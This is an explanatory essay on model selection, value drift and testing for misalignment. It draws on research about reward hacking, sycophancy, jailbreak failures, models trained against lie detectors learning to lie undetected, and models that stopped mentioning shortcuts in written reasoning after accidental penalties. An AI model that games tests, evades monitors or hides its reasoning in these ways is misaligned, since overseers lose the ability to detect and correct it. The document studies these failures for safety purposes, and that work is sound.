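Differences between checkpoints may not show until later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes versions of a small model that shared most of their pretraining and differed only in the last stretch of data. After identical fine-tuning, a further round of identical training weakened their tendency to refuse harmful requests by different amounts. Processing the weights after training can also change which checkpoint looks best. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that checkpoints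 that looked worse before averaging or combining sometimes gave better results afterwards. On a set of satellite images, choosing checkpoints by their results after this processing reduced the error rate by more than three percentage points. A developer who wants to choose a pretraining checkpoint for how it will eventually behave may therefore have to post-train every candidate first, which makes each one much more expensive.

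### Variation among separate runs

Checkpoints of one run share most of their history, so they are not independent draws. If a fraction r of the variance in value comes from something all the candidates share, selection can't affect that part, and the expected gain falls to √(1−r)·E<sub>N</sub>. If r were 0.9, picking the best of 94 checkpoints from a single run would gain 0.79 standard deviations, less than the 1.03 from picking the best of four independent runs.

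Training runs can differ a good deal even when the data and settings are the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeating a fine-tuning recipe with a different random seed, which changed the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the data. The results varied by about twice the 3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes sets of five runs that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This variation makes it harder for researchers to compare recipes, but it gives a developer different candidates to choose from.

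Only a few studies compare how much scores vary between checkpoints of one run with how much they vary between separate runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, variation between a run's last checkpoints correlated strongly with variation between runs, but that doesn't mean the two are equally large. On one science benchmark, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a run spanned just 1.7 points. Ranjan and colleagues found that averaging the checkpoints of one run on the satellite images gave only about half the improvement of combining separate runs, presumably because models from separate runs make more varied mistakes.

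The most relevant evidence for values concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separately pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, then post-trained two copies of each model with the examples in a different order. They gave all 150 models about 3,200 harmful requests, written to get around safety training, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse. Two copies from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same requests, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81.

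The models also differed in their overall rate of failure. The mixture of data accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. If these shares are right, picking the best of 16 copies that differ only in post-training would improve the failure rate by about 0.77 standard deviations. Picking the best of four or five separate pretraining runs on the same data would improve it as much. But the models were small and the shares are uncertain. The 19%, for example, could be anywhere from 11% to 37%.

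Separate pretraining runs are also the most expensive candidates to produce. Chang, Kuo and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each run of a model with seven billion weights took about 15,000 hours of computation on a single A100, a type of AI chip. The largest models cost far more, so a developer is unlikely to train 16 of them from scratch to keep one. Most candidates will be checkpoints and post-trained copies from a few pretraining runs, and these differ least from one another.

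Even models trained on different data mixtures tended to fail to refuse the same requests (correlation 0.78). Nearly all of them refused the plainest harmful requests and failed against the strongest attacks. A developer choosing among these models could have found one with a lower failure rate, but probably not one that withstood the strongest attacks.

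## Whether repeated selection corrects drift or only filters it

Over successive generations of models, small gains from selection can add up, but so can drift. Selection *corrects* drift if it brings a model's values back to where people want them and keeps them there. It merely *filters* drift if it removes the worst candidates while the values of the rest keep drifting.

### The balance between drift and selection

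Suppose a single number measures how good a model's values are. In each generation, training lowers the average by d. The candidates vary around this new average with a standard deviation of s, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score out of N. If the score's correlation with true value is ρ, the winner is on average ρ·s·E<sub>N</sub> better than a typical candidate. The net change per generation is therefore

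ρ·s·E<sub>N</sub> − d

With eight candidates, E<sub>N</sub> is 1.42. If ρ is 0.5 and s is 1, selection offsets a drift of up to 0.71 per generation. With a drift of 0.5, the model would still improve by 0.21 per generation. With a drift of 1, it would get worse by 0.29 per generation, or 2.9 over ten generations. If the developer picked candidates at random, it would get worse by 10 over the same ten generations.

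Adding candidates helps only against fairly slow drift. With the same ρ and s, offsetting a drift of 1 takes 28 candidates, a drift of 1.5 takes more than 400, and a drift of 2 takes nearly 20,000. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 would offset a drift of 1 with the original eight candidates.

Selection offsets much less drift per trait when values consist of many traits. If there are 25 independent traits and the developer selects for their average, each trait gains 0.14 standard deviations per generation, a fifth of what it would gain if selected for alone. A drift of 0.2 per generation on every trait would then outpace selection, and after ten generations each trait would be about 0.6 standard deviations worse. If only one trait were drifting, the developer could select for it alone and offset a drift of up to 0.71 per generation.

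The formula assumes that the next generation inherits all of the winner's advantage, which is reasonable if training continues from the winner's weights. If the winner only writes examples for a new model, some of its good conduct may not show up in those examples. If the new model inherits half of the advantage, selecting among eight candidates offsets a drift of only 0.36.

The formula also assumes that s is constant. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and reports that their values became more concentrated over time, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Training base models to follow instructions also narrowed their values and shifted them in directions that differed between models. If a developer's own candidates become more alike in the same way, s falls and each selection has less effect.

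Successive releases can become more or less vulnerable to attack. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how often attacks got harmful responses from eight releases in four model families. Between the two phases of testing, the success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Within the GPT family, text-only attacks became slightly less successful, while multimodal attacks succeeded 18% more often. These are net changes after each developer had trained, tested and chosen its models, so they don't measure drift separately from selection.

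### Drift that all the candidates share

When reviewers only compare new candidates with each other, their choice carries zero bits about any drift the candidates share, however many candidates there are. Adding the same amount to every candidate's value doesn't change their order, so the reviewers would make the same choice whether the whole generation had stayed where it was or slipped by five standard deviations.

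Choosing the best candidate can still offset shared drift, because it raises the average. But it raises the average by the same amount however fast the drift is, so it may be enough when drift is slow and far too little when drift is fast.

Suppose the reviewers can always identify the best of eight candidates, s is 1, and the drift is 2. The winner will be 0.58 worse than its predecessor on average, and 83% of the time none of the eight will be as good as the predecessor. The reviewers couldn't detect this by comparing the candidates with each other, since the best one would still lead the others by the usual margin.

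Selection can't reduce a fault that all candidates have to the same degree. This could happen if they all learned to flatter users from the same examples. The copies from one pretraining run came close to this, since they failed to refuse nearly the same set of harmful requests.

Detecting shared drift requires a reference point that doesn't drift. One possibility is a test with a fixed passing mark, such as a limit on the share of users' false claims that a model endorses. Another is to include an older model in blind comparisons. If reviewers prefer last year's model to every new candidate, the developer knows something has gone wrong.

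The developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint. With perfect reviewers, a developer could keep the model's values from getting worse by reverting whenever every candidate's values were worse than the old model's. In practice, reviewers make mistakes. Reverting also gives up the new abilities the developer was trying to add, so a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to accept a small decline. Several small declines can add up to a large one unless the developer keeps the same reference model instead of replacing it at each release.

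People's standards may also change as they use the models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which models train on outputs that users prefer, and those preferences change in response to the models. It identifies drifting preferences and loss of diversity as the main risks, and uses fixed reference data to influence where the loop settles. A reviewer used to flattery might rate an honest model as cold, and adding an old model to the comparison would not help if the reviewer now liked the old model less.

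### How much selection can maintain against mutation

Population genetics has a similar problem: selection puts information into genomes and mutation wears it away. (What biologists call genetic drift is random change in how common a gene variant is. Drift in models is more like mutation.)

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure this information by comparing what evolves under selection with what would evolve without it. If selection completely determines n letters of DNA, each of which could have been any of four, it has put 2n bits into the genome. They prove that the information gained per generation is at most

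k·N·C bits

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, the KL divergence between the parents that selection picks and parents picked at random. It is zero if all individuals are equally likely to reproduce, and rises as their chances become more unequal.

Picking the best of 16 candidates as the only parent is about as unequal as selection can be. C is then log<sub>2</sub> 16, or 4 bits, and the bound is 64 bits. But the lasting gain is only 4 bits, the most a single choice can give. The bound is higher because it counts a separate choice of parent for each of the 16 offspring, and here all 16 choices are the same.

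Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* derives an older result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that gives the same number. Spreading a variant from a fraction p<sub>0</sub> of the population to all of it has a total cost of selection of −ln p<sub>0</sub> nats, however quickly it happens. If the variant starts in one individual out of 16, this is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. Haldane's calculation leaves out chance, and Hledík and colleagues show that in a finite population of size N, weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of cost instead of one. A developer who keeps a single winner uses selection in its least efficient form.

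Fruit of Preterition notes that most mutations are harmful and that natural selection uses most of its capacity to remove them. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, under strong selection, each unit of selection cost per generation maintains about ln 2/μ bits of information, where μ is the chance that any one element of the genome mutates. If μ is 0.01, this comes to 69 bits. Picking the best of 16 in every generation has a cost of 4 units, so it would maintain about 277 bits.

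Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, found a limit of the same order, ln(N)/μ, for organisms that reproduce without recombination, so that offspring never combine the genes of several parents. In the paper's thought experiment, an imprisoned geneticist can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. A colleague outside catches one and reads its genome. The longest message the prisoner can send measures how much information selection can put into a genome.

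Suppose a genome has 10,000 elements, each either right or wrong, and each has a 1% chance of flipping in every generation. The breeder makes 16 copies of the best genome, lets them mutate, and keeps the best copy. After many generations, the number of right elements levels off at about 5,880. At that point, mutation spoils about 59 right elements per generation and repairs about 41 wrong ones, for an average loss of 18. The number right varies between copies with a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 16 has about 18 more right elements than the average copy, which offsets the loss.

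In general, selection holds the genome at the point where

2μ(p − ½) = E<sub>N</sub>·√(μ/L)

A genome with L elements, of which a fraction p are right, contains about (2/ln 2)·L·(p − ½)<sup>2</sup> bits of information from selection. Substituting for p cancels L and gives E<sub>N</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2μ ln 2), or 225 bits for the example, close to the 277 from the simpler formula. If the breeder judged genomes by a score with a ρ of 0.5, the gain per generation would halve and the maintained information would fall to a quarter, about 56 bits.

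Recombination raises the limit to the order of 1/μ<sup>2</sup>, because offspring can combine good elements that arose in different parents. With the same mutation rate, a long genome and a large enough population, Watkins's formula gives about 1,150 bits. Merging models is a rough equivalent, but averaging two sets of weights mixes everything in them, so a developer can't take one model's honesty without its other traits.

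The analogy holds in that a model's successor may lose what selection achieved, so some of the selection in each generation only restores what was lost. The 225 bits are about a ninth of the information in a page of written principles. Selection adds at most 4 bits per generation, so accumulating 225 would take more than 50 generations of models. Developers would therefore be limited by how slowly selection adds information long before they reached the limit on how much it can maintain.

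But nobody knows what μ would be for a model's values, and values are not 10,000 independent switches. Mutations also arise separately in each offspring, so some offspring escape any given error, whereas candidates that learn from the same examples are likely to acquire the same errors. Selection is less able to remove those shared errors than the calculation suggests.

Other differences favour developers. They can return to a saved checkpoint, which doesn't mutate, whereas a species can't go back to its ancestors. They can also train a model directly on examples of the conduct they want, instead of waiting for a useful variant to turn up as breeders must. Without selection, a genome in this calculation would become random, but a model pretrained on human writing would still learn a great deal about what people value. Selection could add the few hundred bits to that knowledge.

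### Training on selected outputs

Developers can also select among a model's outputs and train the next model on the ones they keep. This allows thousands or millions of choices per model generation instead of a few, and several papers work out the long-run result of repeating the process.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) start from image generators that offer four pictures and let the user pick one. Users are more likely to pick pictures with a higher reward, a number that represents their preferences, and the next model trains on the picks. They prove that the average reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to how much the reward varies between outputs. Over many rounds, this variation shrinks to zero and the average reward stops rising.

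Even with unlimited rounds of selection and a model that learns its training data perfectly, choosing among outputs only filters what the first model produced. The outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to each other as in the first model, and anything the first model never produced is still missing.

Repeated selection also lets the model move further from the original. When users choose among very many options, t rounds of selection give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. After ten rounds, the penalty is a tenth as strong as after one.

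Mixing in fixed reference data, from people or from the first model, prevents this. If λ is the ratio of selected outputs to reference data and K is the number of options per choice, the model's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K−1)) nats, provided λ is below 1/(K−1). With four options and one selected output for every four reference examples, the limit is 1.39 nats, even after a thousand generations. The average reward still ends up higher than in the reference data.

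Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. They kept pictures that a classifier was confident about, whatever the object was. Over ten rounds, some kinds became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them. When the training data also included real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the classifier's average confidence still rose. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect a model when some of the selection was malicious.

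A company and its users may also want different things. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which the company selects outputs for training and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. If some outputs are ideal for both, only those survive. Otherwise, the company's preferences determine which outputs survive, and the public can only choose among them. The paper also proves that, when the two disagree, no such process can simultaneously preserve what each side likes, give both equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point.

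Selection can do more than filter if the selector knows something that the model doesn't. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier, which is a person or model that accepts or rejects each generated example by a fixed rule. Their mathematical results are for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Without a verifier, each new model is on average the same as the last one, but with added random error, so nothing corrects earlier errors. A verifier brings the model closer each round to what the verifier treats as correct, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

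In one experiment, Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits. For each round of retraining, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits picked the most realistic tenth of the model's outputs. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 digits. Retraining without the verifier made the images much worse.

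A verifier can correct drift by supplying knowledge that the first model lacked, but the model also moves towards the verifier's errors. With a slightly biased verifier, results improve at first and then level off or get worse. With a strongly biased one, the model can end up worse than it started. Stricter selection of examples gets the model to the same result faster. If the verifier is itself a recent model that developers update with each generation, the target drifts too.

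A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a threshold for a simple task in which every answer is right or wrong. If the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones, a model trained on enough of the answers it keeps will learn the task perfectly, provided the original error rate is below

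1/(1 + ψ/φ)

When the original error rate is above the threshold, the model learns the opposite of the truth, because wrong answers outnumber right ones among those the verifier keeps. The threshold is 75% for a verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the verifier keeps both equally often, the threshold is 50%, the same as with no verifier.

Models often can't do this checking themselves. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was close enough for 60% of problems, but the answer it rated most likely was right for only 19%. A newer model is not necessarily a better judge either. In another experiment, they used Llama-3 to select news summaries written by the older Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its selections were about as useful for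 training as a random sample, while Llama-2's own selections improved the next model.

All these theories assume that the selection standard is known and can be applied to each output. That is realistic for eigenvalues, but for human values a developer would first have to find a verifier that detects dishonesty and doesn't share the model's faults.

### Labelling and selection in consistency training

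Selecting outputs and training on them are separate steps, and either could change a model's values. Africa and Mani (2026), two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to separate these effects in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They studied consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers across different samples or wordings of a question. It needs few or no human labels because the model provides its own.

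The researchers trained 108 open models to misbehave. Some exploited flaws in tests (reward hacking), and some gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment). Others relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, or agreed with users who gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems (sycophancy). The researchers then applied seven methods of consistency training and measured each model's behaviour before and after, in a total of 602 runs.

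Across the five methods in which a model labels its own training data, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment fell in 72%. Sycophancy usually rose, and fell in only 25% of runs. Reliance on misleading cues rose as often as it fell.

Selection among answers explained little of the improvement. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes misbehaviour more or less common, depending on whether misbehaviour is more or less common among high-scoring answers. In most of their experiments, the score was nearly unrelated to misbehaviour. In one case, the share of bad answers stayed between 47% and 56% across the range of scores.

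They also varied the number of candidate answers per question from one to 16 in a model that had learned reward hacking. With one candidate, and therefore no selection, two of the methods reduced reward hacking by 17 and 22 percentage points, at least as much as with more candidates. The researchers conclude that the reduction came mainly from the labelling process, which produced training answers that differed from what the model would normally write. Replacing some of the labels with answers from the original 8-billion-weight model reduced reward hacking further, whereas using answers from a stronger 70-billion-weight model made the training less effective. This fits the idea that an older reference model can be more useful than a newer, more capable one.

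Sycophancy was the exception. Training on one unselected answer per question lowered it by only 0.7 points. Picking the answer the model was most confident in raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8. Having an outside reward model pick the answers also raised it. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When most of a model's answers share a fault, selecting for agreement or confidence tends to reinforce it.

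These experiments selected among answers rather than finished models, and the faults were artificial. The increase in sycophancy nearly disappeared in models that had already learned to follow instructions, and a few runs with 70-billion-parameter models showed more reward hacking instead of less. Still, developers who check only how they select candidates could miss the larger effect of how they produce training data.

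### When selection corrects drift

Selection can correct a fault if candidates differ in how badly they have it, the score reflects it, and drift is slow enough. Endorsing users' false claims may be such a fault, because it is narrow, people can measure it with questions that have known answers, and the passing mark can stay the same across generations. The consistency-training experiments show that a model's own confidence would be a poor score for this purpose.

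Selection mostly filters drift rather than correcting it when many traits change slowly together. All the candidates share most of the change, so choosing among them does little to correct any one trait. Tests that miss part of what matters add to the problem. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) found that deceptive beliefs could become permanent in a simulated population even when the correlation between test results and true value was 0.8.

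Developers could estimate which situation they are in by giving the same tests to the predecessor and to every new candidate, including those they reject. The gap between the predecessor's score and the candidates' average estimates d, and the spread of the candidates' scores estimates s. The winner's score alone would hide the drift, because it includes the gain from selection.

Slow drift takes a long time to measure this way. With eight independent candidates and an s of 1, the estimate of d has a standard error of 0.35, which is too large to detect a drift of 0.2 per generation. Combining ten generations reduces the error to about 0.11, but by then the drift has added up to two standard deviations. A developer who can't wait that long needs more candidates in each generation, or enough fresh human data in training to make the new model's values depend less on the previous model.

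## Rejecting models with a test, training against it and retraining after a failure

Besides picking the best of several candidates, a developer can test models for misalignment and refuse to release any that fail. After a failure, it can discard the model and train another, add the test to the training so that later models learn to pass, or find out what went wrong and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. How much evidence a pass provides that a model is aligned depends on which of these the developer did.

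### Discarding failures and trying again

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used a simple example to argue that rejecting models with a test is very different from training against it. In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, most of them bad, and picks one at random for each run. Only 10% of runs produce an aligned model (the *base rate*). The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

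Out of 1,000 runs, 100 would produce an aligned model, and 90 of those models would pass. The other 900 runs would produce misaligned models, and 90 of those would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the base rate. Since 180 of the 1,000 models pass, getting a model that passes takes about 5.6 runs on average. About one time in seven, the first ten models all fail the test.

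The general rule is Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies them by 9. Each result gives about 0.21 bits of information on whether the model is aligned. A perfect test would give 0.47 bits, because a base rate of 10% leaves little uncertainty to remove.

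A 50% chance of alignment is a poor basis for releasing a powerful model, but passing a second test raises the chance to 90% if that test is as good as the first and their errors are independent. It takes about 11 runs to get a model that passes both tests.

The same procedure does much worse when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If the base rate is 1% and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. Passing three independent tests as good as MacDermott's would raise it from 1% to 88%, but the developer would need about 120 runs to find a model that passes all three.

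### Adding the test to training

Suppose the developer instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for every misaligned model that fails, another misaligned model with nearly the same weights passes. Training changes weights in small steps, so it will probably reach the nearby model that passes instead of a distant one that is aligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

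MacDermott illustrates the difference with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it speaks French. Bob uses the same test, but people see a poster announcing the question and the prize before they reach him. Passers-by who speak no French look up the translation, and Bob ends up with someone no more likely than average to speak French.

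Discarding models doesn't give them that chance to adapt. Like picking the best of N candidates, it can make any kind of model more common only up to a limit, here 5.6 times. Training has no such limit and could make a rare kind of model, such as one that is very good at hiding its aims, the usual result.

The low bandwidth of selection is an advantage here because it provides little information about the test to fit a model to. Ten pass-or-fail results can give the people designing the next run at most ten bits about the test, while a training run that scores millions of answers can convey far more.

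The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10% figure depends on how the penalty changes the course of training. MacDermott presents 10% only as the likely outcome.

### When attempts fail for the same reason

MacDermott's calculation treats every run as independent, with a known 10% chance of success. But the same people usually devise all the training ideas, drawing on the same theories and the same pretraining data. Depending on how hard alignment is, many of their ideas may work or none may. Each failure is therefore evidence that the remaining ideas will fail too.

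Suppose the developer thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, and uses the same test as before. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is about 75%. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only about 9%.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

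The figures fall because a long series of failures is much less likely if the base rate is 50% than if it is 1%. With a base rate of 50%, half of all models would pass, and ten failures in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries. With a base rate of 1%, this would happen 32% of the time. After ten failures in a row, the developer should put the chance that the base rate is 50% at about 0.3%. Nearly all the models that can still be expected to pass are misaligned ones that the test fails to catch.

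If the developer knew that the base rate was 25.5%, the average of the two possibilities, a pass would mean a 75% chance of alignment however many models had failed before. So the whole decline comes from uncertainty about the base rate. Because of this uncertainty, people deciding on a release need to know how many earlier models failed. If they see only the successful candidate and its test results, they may believe the chance is 75% when it is 9%.

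Chang, Kuo and colleagues' results on refusals suggest that retraining with small changes makes the attempts even more alike. A developer who keeps repeating post-training from one base model may in effect be testing the same model until one copy passes by luck.

### Learning from failures and training on the test anyway

Developers usually choose their next training idea based on how earlier models scored, and they usually aim for the highest score, not just a pass. MacDermott accepts this but argues that the process is still much closer to random search than training is. People have long tuned machine-learning systems this way on held-out data, and although the systems can overfit to that data, they do so much less than to the training data. Choosing the model with the highest score also inflates the winner's score, even if nobody adapts anything to the test.

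Learning from scores can also be the best use of a test. A developer could use several cheap runs to find out which training ideas produce models that fail, then drop those ideas. This would raise the base rate for all later runs, whereas discarding one model and picking another idea at random from the same list would leave it unchanged.

Some replies to MacDermott argue that training on the test can be better than using it only to reject models. The result depends on both the base rate of aligned models and the quality of the test, and training may change both. Suppose that training on the test raises the base rate from 10% to 30%, but also raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%. If 90% of aligned models still pass, a passing model has a 56% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% chance without this training. The developer also needs only about two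 runs to get a passing model, instead of 5.6. If training made the test useless, it would have to raise the base rate above 50% to improve on the original 50% chance.

Training against a test is most likely to improve a model's values early on, when the model may be too weak to fake good conduct and rewarding it may shape the model's values before it can learn to fake them. The same test might be useless on the finished model, which could pass it regardless of its values.

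If a developer can afford only two runs, the chance that at least one passes MacDermott's test is 33%. If both fail and the developer releases one of the models anyway, that model has a 1.2% chance of being aligned. Under those conditions it makes sense to do whatever gives the first run the best chance of producing an aligned model, even if that makes the test less informative.

Some tests do harm whether a developer uses them to reject models or to train them. If a developer rewards models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that honestly reports its small faults will do worse than a misaligned one that never admits anything. Aligned models are then less likely to pass than misaligned ones, and the developer would do better to release the first model it trained than to use the test.

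### Experiments with lie detectors

Whether training against a detector produces honesty or evasion is partly an empirical question. Cundy and Gleave (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples to study it in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Each example contains background information, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

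The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. It was a simple statistical classifier that read the internal activity of an open model with 8 billion weights. They then simulated people labelling the remaining examples with the detector's help. These simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie and 5% when it caught the lie. The best strategy for a model trained on these labels was therefore to lie without triggering the detector.

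The outcome depended heavily on the training method. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, models trained this way lied in over 85% of their answers. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers that it didn't write. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers when the detectors were realistic.

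Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model that generates many answers to the same question can learn which lies escape the detector, while a model trained on a single pair of answers mostly learns how often labellers preferred lies overall. Discarding finished models allows even less exploration, since the test never affects their weights. The experiment therefore supports MacDermott's distinction, but suggests it is a matter of how much exploration is possible rather than a sharp boundary.

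It also shows that training against a detector doesn't always fail. A model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The result also depended on the penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the penalty. With a very weak penalty, the answers all began with the same cautious phrase. A human reader would have noticed this, but the detector missed it.

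A lower threshold would have exposed some of the deception, but it would also have flagged more honest answers. The model trained against the weaker detector scored just below the level that counted as a lie, but many of its scores were still well above those of honest answers. A developer who records only passes and failures would miss this difference.

These small models had learned to be honest before the experiment, and the labels deliberately rewarded undetected lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a follow-up from FAR.AI, studies a more natural case. Its coding tasks tempt models to write programs that contain the expected test results instead of solving the problem. When the researchers trained against a deception detector, models either stayed honest or learned to hide their deception from it in one of two ways.

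A very accurate detector can fail too if its errors follow a pattern. Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on coding tasks where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. It learned to exploit systematic flaws both in detectors that read its internal activity and in language models acting as judges. Monitors that gave the model more information during training reduced cheating more, but models also evaded them more often. Counting bits would suggest this trade-off, because a model that learns more about a monitor can better fit its behaviour to that monitor, including to its mistakes.

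Wong and Engels then used what they had learned to design monitors for two other settings, where the model could flatter patients in medical chats or invent facts in biographies. Some of these monitors reduced the misbehaviour to the level seen before training. Adding easier problems to the coding tasks also reduced cheating, presumably because the model could succeed honestly more often. This change addresses the cause of the cheating and gives the model no information about the monitor.

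### Accidental penalties on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should never train on signals like this, because the model could learn to hide its thinking and developers could then no longer tell when something is wrong. The usual policy is therefore to reward or penalise only the final answer. Several companies have accidentally broken this policy, and the results are the closest that commercial development has come to a test of the argument.

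*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent.

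The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on what the model said would have reported an improvement while the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

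Suppose a test like MacDermott's missed misaligned models as often as the reasoning failed to mention shortcuts. If 10% of models were aligned, a pass would mean a 47% chance of alignment at the start of the run and 22% at the end, though the test would look the same to the people using it.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, during parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem with a new automated system that scans training runs. The company saw no clear loss in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

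In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research largely agreed and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the initial worry. The remaining worry is about rare but important statements. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of those episodes and received a lower reward each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning it, and general measures of the reasoning might not have changed.

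*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the reasoning to the reward signal, at least the second such incident at the company. Such accidents could also affect later models. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning. Rewarding only final answers can also change what a model writes in its reasoning, so keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully preserve its value as a test.

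Google's result and OpenAI's are compatible. A penalty aimed directly at shortcuts puts strong pressure on a model to stop mentioning them. The pressure is much weaker when a grader happens to see the reasoning in a small share of episodes. Nobody knows how much of this weaker pressure would lead a large model to begin hiding something.

### Auditing, diagnosing and retraining

A developer who doesn't want to throw away an expensive model or train it against the tests can try to find and remove the cause of a failure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes building the whole alignment process around this approach. The proposal concerns early models with roughly human expertise, and assumes that developers won't yet understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time.

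Developers fine-tune a pretrained base model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and at several points during this process they audit it with many methods at once. They might inspect its internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt it in ways that don't resemble a chat with an assistant. Anthropic expects no single method to be reliable, but thinks about half a dozen good ones could together catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in such a model.

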